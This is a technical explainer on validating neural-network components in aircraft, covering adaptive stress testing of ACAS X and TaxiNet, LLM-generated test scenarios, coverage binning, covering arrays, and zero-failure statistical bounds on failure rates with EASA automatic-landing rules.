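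In one experiment, SYSAI varied the brightness and contrast of the camera image. Every run started from the same position and heading and lasted 1,500 images. Successful runs ended near the far end of the runway, close to the centreline. In most of the other runs, the aircraft veered left onto the grass. The border between success and failure was curved, so separate limits for brightness and contrast would either allow some unsafe combinations or forbid some safe ones.

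One run counted as unsuccessful because the engine ran out of fuel at the start and the aircraft never moved, which had nothing to do with the camera. Automated searches can produce many such results, so someone has to check the failing runs before counting them.

In another experiment, He and colleagues moved a black square of constant size around the image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. In most positions the square made little difference, but in a few, mainly near the horizon and the front wheel, it caused a drastic loss of performance. The ODD table in the landing-aid example gives only the share of the lens that dirt covers. "Dirt on 3% of the lens" could be easy or severe depending on where the dirt is, so the scenario record also needs its position. Real dirt is usually out of focus and partly transparent, so a sharp black square may be a harder or an easier test than real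 dirt.

SYSAI also found the shadow problem. The developers had trained the network on images from 9 am, and the success rate stayed fairly high until about 1 pm, then dropped sharply when the wing's shadow reached the visible part of the runway. The experiment allowed deviations of up to 40 feet (12 metres) from the centreline, eight times TaxiNet's limit, so the failures were large deviations. Both systems used a wing-mounted camera and X-Plane, so the agreement between their results does not show how well the simulator reproduces real shadows.

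### Searching for the likeliest path to a failure

Unlike the scenarios in the TaxiNet search, which were sets of starting conditions, a collision-avoidance scenario is a sequence of events, because the pilots can turn, climb or descend at any moment. If each pilot had only ten choices per second, one aircraft would have 10⁵⁰ possible sequences in a 50-second encounter. Many of these sequences end in a collision that no system could prevent, such as when one aircraft suddenly dives at another just below it. A search for any failure would return such cases, and developers would learn little from them.

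Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and its use on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. The prototypes were conventional compiled software, but the method works the same way for a neural network because it needs no access to the system's internals.

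A second program takes the role of an adversary. At each step it chooses the disturbances, here the pilots' manoeuvres, and it learns by reinforcement learning which choices bring the highest total reward. The reward has three parts:

- If the encounter ends in a failure, the program receives a large fixed reward.
- If it ends without one, the program loses points equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.
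- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x | s), the logarithm of how likely disturbance x is in situation s.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the program ranks more likely sequences higher. Suppose one sequence has three manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each, and another has two with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 0.01. The first sequence has an overall probability of 0.001, and its logarithms add up to −6.9. The second has an overall probability of 0.0025, and its logarithms add up to −6.0. If both end in a failure, the program ranks the second higher, even though it contains the least likely manoeuvre.

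The program explores the sequences by building a tree in which each branch is a different continuation of the encounter. It returns more often to branches that have earned high rewards, but adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried. The program could not access the internal state of the ACAS X software, so it could not save an encounter halfway and resume it. Instead, it controlled the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, which also lets engineers replay any failure exactly.

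The failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Lee and colleagues took 100 starting situations from a statistical model of US air traffic, chosen so that a near collision was likely without intervention. They gave the program 2,000 attempts at each and found a near collision in 18 of the situations. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between the system's advice and the pilots' response. The aircraft that had been above was then below, so the advice to climb took it towards the other one.

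Other failures involved unusually fast turns, or pilots who at first did the opposite of what the system advised. Most had several causes. With three aircraft, the program found near collisions in 25 of 100 situations. Aircraft exchange messages in pairs to agree on which one should climb. In some of the near collisions, these messages contradicted each other, and all three aircraft received the same instruction. The ACAS X team already knew about this rare problem, which suggests that the search can find real design weaknesses.

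For the two-aircraft encounters, the researchers also ran plain random simulation for the same computing time as the guided search. The random simulation found no near collisions, while the guided search found more as computing time increased.

A variant called differential stress testing runs two systems side by side and rewards the search program when one fails and the other does not. Across 2,700 starting situations, the program found 28 sequences in which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and 39 in which the reverse happened. ACAS X alerts later to avoid unnecessary alarms, which sometimes left it less time to respond when an aircraft was climbing or descending fast. The same method would suit a retrained network because it searches directly for scenarios that the old version handled and the new one does not.

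The result depends on what the program is allowed to vary and on how well the probabilities match reality. In these experiments the sensors had no noise, so the search could not find a failure caused by a bad measurement. The simulator also left out the traffic alerts that warn pilots before the system gives advice. Sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft are therefore even rarer in reality than the model assumed.

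Another weakness is that once the program finds one failure, it stops looking for different ones and spends the remaining runs making that failure more probable. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification methods in general tend to converge on a single failure. Starting from many different situations, as in the ACAS X tests, reduces the problem.

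*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applied the method to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A filter first reduced each image to 8 by 16 brightness values, and the network had only 32 hidden units, partly so that a separate program could verify it quickly. A method that works on 128 input values may work less well on the full images that a runway detector receives.

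### Scenarios proposed by language models

The methods described so far can search only the parameters that a tester has defined. A language model can generate scenarios in words from a written description of the system, and these might include conditions that the tester did not include. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) describes a system of this kind that runs on a laptop.

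The search runs in a loop. One language model reads the requirements and descriptions of the tested system and its surroundings, and writes four scenarios as structured text. A different model criticises them, and the first revises them. A simulator then runs each scenario 50 times. If the tested system succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, has more than 24 collisions or completes less than three-quarters of its task on average, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, that model receives short descriptions of recent scenarios and must write different ones.

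Hodge and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated robot in a circular room. The robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles, which it sensed with seven laser beams. They compared 512 scenarios from the language models with 512 from each of two random generators. The language models' scenarios led to more collisions and more unfinished tasks, but covered less of the possible range. The models tended to place obstacles along eight compass directions and usually chose 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the highest numbers allowed.

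That preference makes the comparison difficult to interpret. More obstacles and tiles make the task harder wherever they are, and neither random generator always used the maximum. A fairer baseline would always use ten obstacles and 20 tiles, placed at random. The study also did not compare the language models with Bayesian optimisation or the cross-entropy method. Some scenarios exceeded the written limit of ten obstacles, so any failures in them should not count against the robot.

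The models' written descriptions also need checking against the measurements. For the lowest-scoring scenario, the model wrote that moving obstacles away from the start had improved reliability. Collisions did fall, from 144 to 89 over 50 runs, but the robot ran out of time in 15 runs, up from 2. The researchers group failures partly by these descriptions, so a wrong one could lead engineers to misidentify the cause of a failure.

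The study involved no aircraft, camera images or weather, and nothing in the room moved except the robot. It therefore doesn't show whether a language model would propose a scenario such as low sun reflected in standing water, or would mostly combine the highest permitted values of every parameter. For now, a tester could use a language model to suggest entries for the list, then give each one the same feasibility checks and written reasons as any other entry.

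### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft situations, the ACAS X search found no near collision. Lee and colleagues say that, in each case, either no sequence of manoeuvres could have caused one from that starting point, or such a sequence existed and the program missed it. The search results do not show which is true. Corso and colleagues note that confidence grows with further sampling, but how much it grows depends on where the samples were taken.

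Guided searches leave large areas almost untested. For TaxiNet, the distribution that the cross-entropy method reached placed only about 1% of scenarios in 70% of the runway. If the developer fixed the failure at the crossing and then reported 1,000 more runs from the same distribution without a failure, only about ten of them would have tested that 70%, so the result would provide very little evidence about how the system performs on most of the runway.

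When a search finds no failure, the result is easier to judge if the lowest margin is known, along with how it changed during the search. If five searches with different seeds all level off at a lowest margin of about 0.9 metres, that is fairly good evidence that no failure lies nearby, at least in the regions they visited. If the lowest margin was 0.05 metres and still falling when the budget ran out, the search stopped too early. A developer should therefore report the ranges, the method, the number of runs and restarts, the lowest margin and its history, and the number of runs in each part of the ODD.

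A search that finds no failures also provides no evidence about conditions the simulator cannot produce. No search method would have found TaxiNet's afternoon failures if shadows had been switched off in the simulator.

### Why a search does not give the failure rate in service

The ACAS X search found near collisions in 18% of its starting situations. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The first rate is about a thousand times higher mainly because the search was designed to cause near collisions, while ordinary pilots do not try to collide. The difference between versions does not explain a gap that large. The search made 2,000 attempts in each situation and counted the situation if at least one attempt produced a near collision.

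A failure rate from random sampling applies to the mix of conditions sampled, which may differ from the mix in service. TaxiNet failed in 45% of the random runs generated by a Scenic program, but real aircraft do not usually start taxiing 8 metres from the centreline and 30° off course, or spread their movements evenly from dawn to dusk. To get the failure rate in service, the tester needs the operational profile, which states how often each condition occurs in real flights.

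With that profile, a tester can correct for the search's preferences. This technique, importance sampling, gives each run a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is how often condition x occurs in service and q(x) is how often it occurs in the search. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a search makes 100 runs, 80 of them near a runway crossing and 20 elsewhere. Forty of the runs near the crossing fail and all other runs pass, so the raw failure rate is 40%. If only 4% of real taxi runs start near the crossing, each run there has a weight of 0.04/0.8 = 0.05. The corrected rate is 40 × 0.05/100, or 2%.

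The corrected figure is less precise than it looks because it depends heavily on the 20 runs elsewhere, which represent 96% of real operation. Each has a weight of 0.96/0.2 = 4.8, so a single failure among them would have raised the estimate from 2% to 6.8%. If the true failure rate there were 5%, there would still be a 36% chance that all 20 runs passed. Moss and colleagues reduce the number of real runs needed by applying the weights to their fitted model, which can evaluate many more conditions with little computation. The estimate then also depends on the model's accuracy in conditions where the network has hardly been run.

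## How many scenarios to run, and where a figure such as a thousand comes from

No aviation rule appears to prescribe a thousand edge scenarios. A developer who reports that number may have counted combinations of conditions, or covered the combinations of only a few conditions at a time. The developer may also have calculated it from a failure probability, or divided the available time by the length of a run. These methods can give similar numbers that support very different claims, so a test report should state which one the developer used.

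### Running every combination

The simplest plan is to choose a few values for each parameter and run every combination. With k parameters and v values each, that takes vᵏ runs. The ODD table for the camera-based landing aid has ten parameters. If the tester reduces each to two values, ordinary and difficult, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scenarios, enough for a developer to report "more than a thousand". With four values each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 scenarios.

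Both figures are illustrative, but they show how quickly the plan becomes impractical. Scenario GL-014 lasts 39 seconds. At that length, one simulator running in real time would finish 1,024 scenarios in about 11 hours and 1,048,576 in about 473 days.

Most of the 1,024 scenarios are also very unlikely. One has no difficult values, ten have one and 45 have two, while 848 have four or more. If five difficult values each occur independently in 1% of approaches, all five occur together once in ten billion approaches. Yet the suite tests each difficulty at only one setting. "Low sun" might mean 10° in every run, and the suite would then miss the case in GL-014, where the reflection covers the aiming point at 3° but not at 10°.

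### Counting bins in a collision-avoidance system

The VerticalCAS study by Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center shows what it takes to run every combination for an aircraft system. They counted the combinations of bins, then merged all the bins of two inputs into one. In the table, "intruder" means the other aircraft.

| Input | Range | Bins at first | Bins after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
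| Intruder's height relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine possible advisories | 9 | 1 |
| **Combinations** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Two physical rules reduced the 192,000 combinations to 76,416. One removes height differences too large to close in the remaining time. The largest difference that it keeps, in feet, is:

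h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

Here τ is the time to closest approach in seconds, 53.3 feet per second is the maximum vertical rate, and 100 feet is the vertical separation that counts as a near collision. With 10 seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. The other rule removes combinations in which the researchers' aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing.

The team's 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations and 2,001 of the 76,416 (2.62%). Each of the 6,455 combinations contained about 305 rows on average. Low coverage is unsurprising because the simulations had other purposes, but the result shows that a large data set can have little variety.

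Coverage also depends on the width of the bins, so a coverage figure means little without the bin widths and the reasons for them. Each height bin spans 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320. If the bins for height, vertical rate and time were twice as wide, there would be 24,000 combinations before applying the physical rules. The same data would then cover between 3.4% and 27% of them, depending on how closely the visited bins cluster.

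One encounter can fill several empty combinations, because it passes through many as the aircraft approach each other. But an encounter recorded once a second visits only one combination in each one-second bin. When more than about 26 seconds remain, each bin contains about 1,600 relevant combinations (100 heights times 32 vertical rates, less the half in which the aircraft move apart). Filling one of these bins from scratch would take at least about 1,600 encounters, and more if any repeated a combination.

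### Whether the reduction dropped anything relevant to safety

Stefani and colleagues say that their method preserves all safety-relevant combinations. The height rule does this if the intruder flies level, as it did in their scenarios, because the other aircraft cannot close a larger height gap in time at its stated maximum vertical rate.

But intruders also climb and descend, and merging the 32 bins for the intruder's vertical rate leaves those encounters out of the count. Suppose an intruder is 1,000 feet above the other aircraft with 10 seconds left, and descends at 3,200 feet per minute while the other aircraft climbs at the same rate. They close 1,067 feet, so they pass 67 feet apart vertically. The height rule excludes this encounter because 1,000 feet exceeds its limit of 633. According to the study, the limit must use the sum of both vertical rates when the intruder can manoeuvre,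 which would raise it to 1,167 feet and keep the encounter.

The rule about aircraft moving apart can exclude a dangerous case even when the intruder flies level, because the system's advice can turn a growing gap into a shrinking one. For example, an aircraft is 200 feet below the intruder and descending at 500 feet per minute, 15 seconds before closest approach. The network wrongly advises a climb, and the aircraft responds five seconds later by climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. If it changes direction instantly at that point, it reaches the intruder's height at closest approach. A test of a collision-avoidance system should cover this error, but the reduced list contains no such starting point.

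Merging the nine previous advisories causes a different problem, because the right advice can depend on which one was given. A pilot who has just begun to descend needs time to reverse, so "climb" may be correct after no advisory and dangerous after "descend". Stefani and colleagues justify the merging by saying that the previous advisory keeps the advice consistent over time and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. In ACAS Xu, however, the previous advisory also helps determine which network runs. If VerticalCAS has a similar design, a test could mark every combination as covered without running some of its networks.

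The claim therefore holds only if intruders fly level, the previous advisory is ignored, and bad advice never creates a conflict. Restoring the nine advisories alone would increase the 76,416 combinations to 687,744. Restoring the intruder's vertical rate as well would require new physical rules and bring the count much closer to the original 55 million, about 28 times the number of data rows.

Stefani and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and chose its settings to demonstrate the process. In a real test plan, every merged input would need a written justification, just as an excluded scenario would. They also note that a 2023 report by EASA and Collins Aerospace proposed a similar check without specifying how finely to divide the ODD. A developer who follows that report must still choose the bins, and that choice largely determines the number of scenarios.

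### Covering a few parameters at a time

A tester can greatly reduce the number of runs by assuming that a failure depends on only a few parameters. A covering array is a table with one row per run and one column per parameter. If it has strength t, then for any t columns, every combination of their values appears in at least one row. This array of strength 2 covers all pairs of three yes-or-no conditions in four runs instead of eight:

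| Run | Low sun | Standing water | Dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns together contain every combination of yes and no. Running the array would therefore reveal a fault that always appears when the sun is low and there is standing water. It would miss a fault that also needs a dirty lens, because no run combines all three conditions.

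Covering every combination takes at least vᵗ runs, because any t parameters have vᵗ combinations of values and each run contains just one of them. With four values per parameter, that is 16 runs for pairs, 64 for triples and 1,024 for sets of five. Usually no array that small exists. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the smallest sizes known at the time. In the last column below, the lower number is a proven minimum and the higher one is the size of an array that exists.

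| Every combination of | Theoretical minimum, four values each | Runs for ten parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 parameters | 16 | 19 to 24 |
| 3 parameters | 64 | 76 to 112 |
| 4 parameters | 256 | 304 to 508 |
| 5 parameters | 1,024 | 1,216 to 2,044 |
| All 10 parameters | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The minimum of 1,024 runs for covering every combination of values of any five parameters is achievable with five or six parameters, but not with ten. A suite of 1,000 runs could therefore cover every combination for any four of the ten parameters, with almost half the runs to spare, but not for any five. For ten yes-or-no conditions, Colbourn and colleagues give an array that covers all combinations of any five in 56 runs. Running all 1,024 combinations of the ten conditions would take about 18 times as many.

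The tester can also start from the number of runs available. Covering every combination of values for any t parameters, each with v values, takes at least vᵗ runs. With 1,000 runs, each parameter can therefore have at most 31 values for pairs, 10 for triples, five for groups of four and three for groups of five. The practical limits are lower because real arrays need more runs than this minimum.

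Mathematicians do not know the smallest possible size of a covering array in most cases. Arrays for pairs of yes-or-no values are the exception, according to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) reports that the usual reference, Colbourn's tables of the smallest known sizes, was offline at the time. NIST also offers a library of ready-made arrays, though Grömping notes in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* that some are substantially larger than necessary. For a test suite, a somewhat oversized array adds only simulator time.

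The tester must enter the exclusions before the program generates the array. If the tester instead deletes run 4 from the small table because low sun and standing water cannot coincide at that airport, the table also loses two feasible pairs: low sun with a clean lens, and standing water with a clean lens. One difficult value can also hide the others. In thick fog, the right output is "no runway in view", so a run that combines fog, worn markings and a dirty lens hardly tests the last two, although the table lists their combination as covered. The tester can avoid this by generating one array for conditions in which the runway should be visible to the camera and another for those in which it should not.

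### Where the choice of t comes from

Testers usually justify their choice of t with studies of conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, examined 329 error reports from a NASA system that stores and analyses scientific data, and compared the results with those of earlier studies. For each failure, they asked how many conditions had to be true together to trigger it.

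One or two conditions were enough to cause most failures. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to judge, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. More than 70% of the failures in a web browser and a web server needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. The method was less effective for NASA's Remote Agent, which planned a spacecraft's activities. Testing pairs revealed over 80% of two kinds of planning error, but only about half of the errors in Remote Agent's engine and interfaces.

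Kuhn and colleagues concluded that if no failure in a type of software takes more than n conditions to trigger, testing all combinations of n conditions would be almost as good as testing everything. They suggested four to six for n. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the tendency of failures to involve only a few conditions the interaction rule. It offers a free program, ACTS, that generates sets of tests covering combinations of two to six parameters, but warns that such testing does not guarantee finding every defect.

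The argument in the 2004 study depends on two conditions. Each parameter must have a small set of separate values, or ranges within which every value gives the same result, and the software must not depend on complicated sequences of events. A landing camera does not meet the first condition because sun angle and distance vary continuously. A collision-avoidance system also fails the second, because its advice depends on what the aircraft and pilots have done so far.

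None of the systems in the study was a neural network. Kuhn's collection of failure data at NIST includes TCAS, but researchers planted the errors in that program. Planted errors may be easier or harder to trigger than those programmers make by accident.

The rule also depends on how people write code. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that fails when its altitude setting is 0 and its flow is below 2.2 litres per minute. The faulty code runs only when both conditions are true. Programmers seldom write code that checks seven conditions at once, so failures that need seven are rare.

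A network adds up many small influences instead. Suppose six conditions, such as haze and worn markings, each shift a landing aid's position estimate 1.8 metres to the left, and the limit is 10 metres. Any five together produce an error of 9 metres, which is within the limit, but all six produce 10.8 metres. An array of strength 5 might include all six in one run, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The failures in TaxiNet look simpler than that. The runway crossing involved one parameter, the starting position, and the afternoon shadow mainly involved two, time of day and cloud. This is some evidence that testing with a small t can find serious faults in a network. But the researchers found these patterns by plotting results against individual parameters and comparing times of day, which would make failures with one or two causes the easiest to recognise.

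The TaxiNet example also shows that the choice of values can matter more than the array's strength, t. Four evenly spaced starting points, at 0, 667, 1,333 and 2,000 metres, all miss the bad stretch between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, and so do the midpoints of four equal intervals. An array built on either set of values could have missed the fault at any strength.

A better method is to use the array to choose the interval and draw a new random value within it for each run. The interval from 1,000 to 1,500 metres contains the whole bad stretch, so a run in that interval has a 30% chance of starting in the bad stretch. In an array of 24 runs, about six use that interval, which gives an 88% chance that at least one starts in the bad stretch. A covering array is a good way to spread the runs for a neural network, but it does not justify calling the suite almost exhaustive.

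### Working back from a failure probability

Statistics starts from the claim that the developer wants to make. Suppose each run fails with the same probability p, and the runs are independent draws from the conditions that the claim covers, which a list of hand-picked edge scenarios does not provide. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so all n runs pass with probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a long series of passes is unlikely. The zero-failure bound is the highest p still compatible with the result at the chosen confidence. For 95% confidence, it is the value at which n clean runs would have only a 5% chance:

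(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 1,000, p is 0.00299, or about 0.3%. A system that fails in one run in 334 would therefore have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000. For small p, the formula is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Testers call this approximation the rule of three.

To find the number of runs for a target, the tester solves the same equation for n and rounds up:

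n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Highest failure probability to allow | Clean runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% (10⁻⁵) | 299,572 |
| 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | 2,995,731 |

At 90% confidence, 0.1 replaces 0.05 in the formula. A limit of 5% then requires 45 runs without a failure, one fewer than EASA requires in its test of low-visibility approaches.

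In the table, a target of 0.3% needs 998 runs, which is one statistical reason for running a thousand. The developer must still explain why 0.3% is low enough. It might be for a function that can only inconvenience the crew, but it is 3,000 times too high for an event that the landing rules allow once in a million landings.

A developer also has to consider the chance that an acceptable system fails the test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% is well below the bound of 0.3%, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 20,000. The test plan can allow for this by accepting one failure, but supporting the same bound of 0.3% then takes almost 1,600 runs. The tester must set the number of runs and allowed failures before the first run. Otherwise a developer could add runs whenever a failure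 occurs, which would make the stated confidence too high.

### What the automatic-landing rules ask for

Automatic landing is the closest aviation precedent, because applicants already use simulation to show very low failure probabilities. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws the wind, weight and other variables at random for each landing and counts how often the aircraft exceeds a limit. EASA's rule for automatic landing sets the permitted probabilities but not the number of landings to simulate.

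By the formula above, showing a probability of 10⁻⁶ from clean runs alone takes about three million landings. Each case with one variable at its worst value takes another 300,000, because the typical limit is then 10⁻⁵. The average limit for a wing tip or engine touching the ground first is 10⁻⁷, so showing that takes about 30 million. If each landing took 39 seconds in real time, three million would take 3.7 years on one computer or about two weeks on a hundred. That many runs are feasible with a simple aircraft model that runs much faster than real time, but much harder with a camera system, because the simulator has to render every image.

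Engineers can reduce the number of runs with subset simulation, which approaches a rare event in steps. The program first runs, say, 1,000 ordinary landings and keeps the 100 that came closest to the limit. It then generates new landings similar to these, keeps the worst tenth, and repeats. Each step reaches events about ten times rarer, so six steps reach a probability of about 10⁻⁶ in roughly 6,000 runs. Like the guided searches, this method can miss a sudden failure in one small set of conditions.

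Another shortcut is to fit a bell curve to the touchdown points and read the probability from its tail. On a bell curve, a probability of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a limit 4.75 standard deviations from the average, but the most extreme of 1,000 runs on that side is typically only about 3.2 standard deviations away, so the estimate relies on extrapolating beyond the data. A learned component may have a separate group of very large errors that the curve does not predict, like the 30-metre deviations TaxiNet produced at the runway crossing.

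For flight tests and piloted simulators, EASA does give numbers:

| Test | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic landings in flight | typically 100 | Check the simulation |
| Landings at a high-elevation airport | typically 10 to 15 | Check the simulation there, or replace it |
| Landings with one engine stopped | typically 10 to 15 | Show that performance is still acceptable |
| Landings near the wind limit | at least 4, at 80% of the limit or more | Check the simulation when the full wind is not available |
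| Simulator approaches with a head-up landing system | 80, covering eight wind directions | Show robustness in limiting winds |
| Low-visibility approaches | 46 if none fails | Show with 90% confidence that no more than 5% fail |

Only the last number has a stated failure rate and confidence. EASA says that programmes have typically used 100 landings, and that the 80 approaches have proved an adequate demonstration. Past experience is a reasonable basis for conventional autopilots, which behave similarly from one aircraft to another. A developer of a learned component cannot simply reuse the numbers, because that experience comes from different technology.

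The 100 landings would be very weak evidence on their own. Even if all of them succeeded, the zero-failure bound would be about 3%, or 30,000 times the permitted average of 10⁻⁶. They are sufficient only because the simulation provides the evidence about rare events. A thousand simulated edge scenarios have no flight evidence to support them unless the developer has checked the simulator against flights in comparable conditions.

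EASA has not yet issued definitive guidance on learned components, so the applicant has to propose a number of scenarios and persuade the authority to accept it.

### Time, review and round numbers

The time available often limits the number of scenarios before any calculation does. A thousand 39-second runs take just under 11 hours, so a team can start them in the evening and have the results the next morning. Three thousand take 32.5 hours. Convenience becomes a stronger reason to choose such numbers when the suite has to run again after every change to the network.

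Reviewing the runs may take longer than simulating them. Suppose an engineer spends three minutes on each run, checking that the simulator produced the intended glare, that the aircraft stayed within the validated range and that the recorded outcome is right. A thousand runs then take 50 hours, more than a working week. Software can do the simple checks, such as confirming the sun angle. Someone should still review every failure, every run with a small margin and a random sample of ordinary passes, because a faulty check could hide a failure.

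Published research also contains many convenient numbers. The search for near collisions in ACAS X began from 100 situations, and the comparison of scenarios written by language models used 512 of each kind, which is a power of two. Such numbers are fine for comparing two search methods, since both get the same number of tests, but they don't show that either method has tested enough of an aircraft's ODD.

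A thousand is also useful in a product announcement because it sounds like a lot. A reader can learn more by asking how the developer arrived at the total. Twenty conditions repeated 50 times each give 1,000 runs but only 20 distinct situations. Ten weather settings on ten runways at ten times of day also give 1,000 runs, which test all combinations of those three parameters but leave out every other parameter in the ODD.

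A tester can legitimately stop when the budget runs out, provided they set the budget without seeing the results. If a team planned 1,500 runs, had its first failure in run 1,001 and reported only the first 1,000, it could truthfully claim a thousand scenarios without a failure. The dated test plan and the full log would reveal the omission.

### Choosing a number for the landing aid

The landing aid with ten parameters needs more than one number, because its developer has several questions to answer. The figures below are an illustration:

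| Part of the test | Runs | How the developer chose the number |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios from the hazard analysis, such as GL-014 | 40 | One for each hazardous combination on the list |
| Covering array with four intervals per parameter | 508 | Every combination of any four parameters |
| Random approaches drawn from the operational profile | 2,995 | Failure probability below 0.1% at 95% confidence, if none fails |

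The total is 3,543 runs, or about 38 hours of simulation at 39 seconds each. The first part has to stay separate because a failure in GL-014 matters even if the other 3,542 runs pass. The array may need fewer than 508 runs if some parameters have fewer than four values, or more if exclusions make the combinations harder to arrange.

Only the 2,995 random approaches support the bound of 0.1%. Including the other 548 would appear to lower the bound to about 0.085%, but the tester did not draw those runs from the operational profile. If one random approach fails, the bound rises to about 0.16%. To support 0.1% with one failure, the original plan would have needed about 4,740 random approaches and another 19 hours of simulation.

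## What a suite without failures shows and does not show

A suite without failures shows that one version of a system met the written criteria in every listed scenario, as reproduced by one simulator. If scenario GL-014 is on the list, this version of the landing aid coped with the simulated reflection on that approach. The result is also a baseline for later versions. If a retrained network fails GL-014, the developer knows that the retraining made something worse.

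If 1,000 runs produce no failures, a developer can use the zero-failure bound to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. The bound holds only if the runs are independent and drawn at random from the operational profile, the system stays the same, the checks catch every failure, and the simulator accurately represents flight.

### Turning a clean suite into a failure rate

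A hand-picked suite violates the assumption that test cases are drawn at random. Suppose the sun's reflection hides the aiming point in 2% of the approaches that a claim covers, and the network fails on every one. A thousand random approaches would almost certainly include at least one of these. A suite that always puts the sun at 10° would include none, so 1,000 passes put no limit on the failure rate. The bound can also be too pessimistic if the tester mostly picked conditions harder for the network than those in service. A reader usually can't tell whether the bound is too optimistic or too pessimistic.

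The tester can fix this within a single edge condition, such as low-sun approaches, by drawing the sun's angle and every other parameter at random from their real distributions among those approaches. The bound then applies to low-sun approaches, but not to flights in general.

Runs are not independent when many of them share a condition that could cause a failure. Suppose a suite has 100 approaches at each of ten runways, and the network cannot find the corners of 5% of the world's runways. For detecting this fault, the suite is equivalent to only ten runs, and there is a 60% chance that none of the ten runways is affected and all 1,000 runs pass.

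Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe such dependence with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If x is the overall failure probability, the chance that n runs all pass is:

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

When λ equals x, the runs are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. When λ is 0.9, failures come in groups of ten on average, and 1,000 clean runs support a bound of 2.9%, about the same as 100 independent runs. When λ is 1, a thousand clean runs provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make reliability assessments "extremely optimistic".

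Clean runs also count only for the system that was tested. Agogino and colleagues describe updates in service as replacing one fixed model with another, so the old model's clean runs do not carry over. Moving a network from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware can also change it. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and Daedalean, calls it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after this move.

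Even without an update, the system's internal state may change during a flight. The filter that smooths the network's estimates has memory, even if the network itself has fixed weights and no memory. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, point out that if the failure probability changes over a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage. A 39-second run that starts with a reset filter is weak evidence about how the same filter will behave after ten hours.

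Undetected failures count as passes. If the checks catch four failures in five, the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.37%. The tests give no bound for a kind of failure that the checks never catch. Suppose a database places a runway's corners 12 metres too far to the left, and the developer uses it both to label the training images and to score the tests. The network learns the error and its answers match the reference, so every run passes even though the aircraft would line up 12 metres off the centreline. Testers can look for such gaps in the checks by comparing the reference with an independent survey and by running the checks on recordings of known failures.

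The last assumption, a faithful simulator, is often the hardest to support. The failure probability in flight is at most the failure probability in simulation plus the probability that a scenario passes in simulation and fails in flight. Suppose a developer flies 20 scenarios chosen at random from those the claim covers, and the simulator predicts every pass/fail result correctly. By the same formula as before, the probability of disagreement could still be as high as 14%. Adding the 0.3% from 1,000 simulated runs gives a bound of about 14% on the failure probability in flight, and another 10,000 simulations would barely change it. Paired measurements of position error can support a tighter bound if the differences between simulation and flight are small and regular.

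### Weighting the result by how often conditions occur

Even when all five assumptions hold within the edge conditions, the bound applies only to flights that meet those conditions. To get a rate for all flights, the tester multiplies the failure probability in each condition by the share of flights in which it occurs, and adds the results:

P(failure per flight) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure, given that condition)

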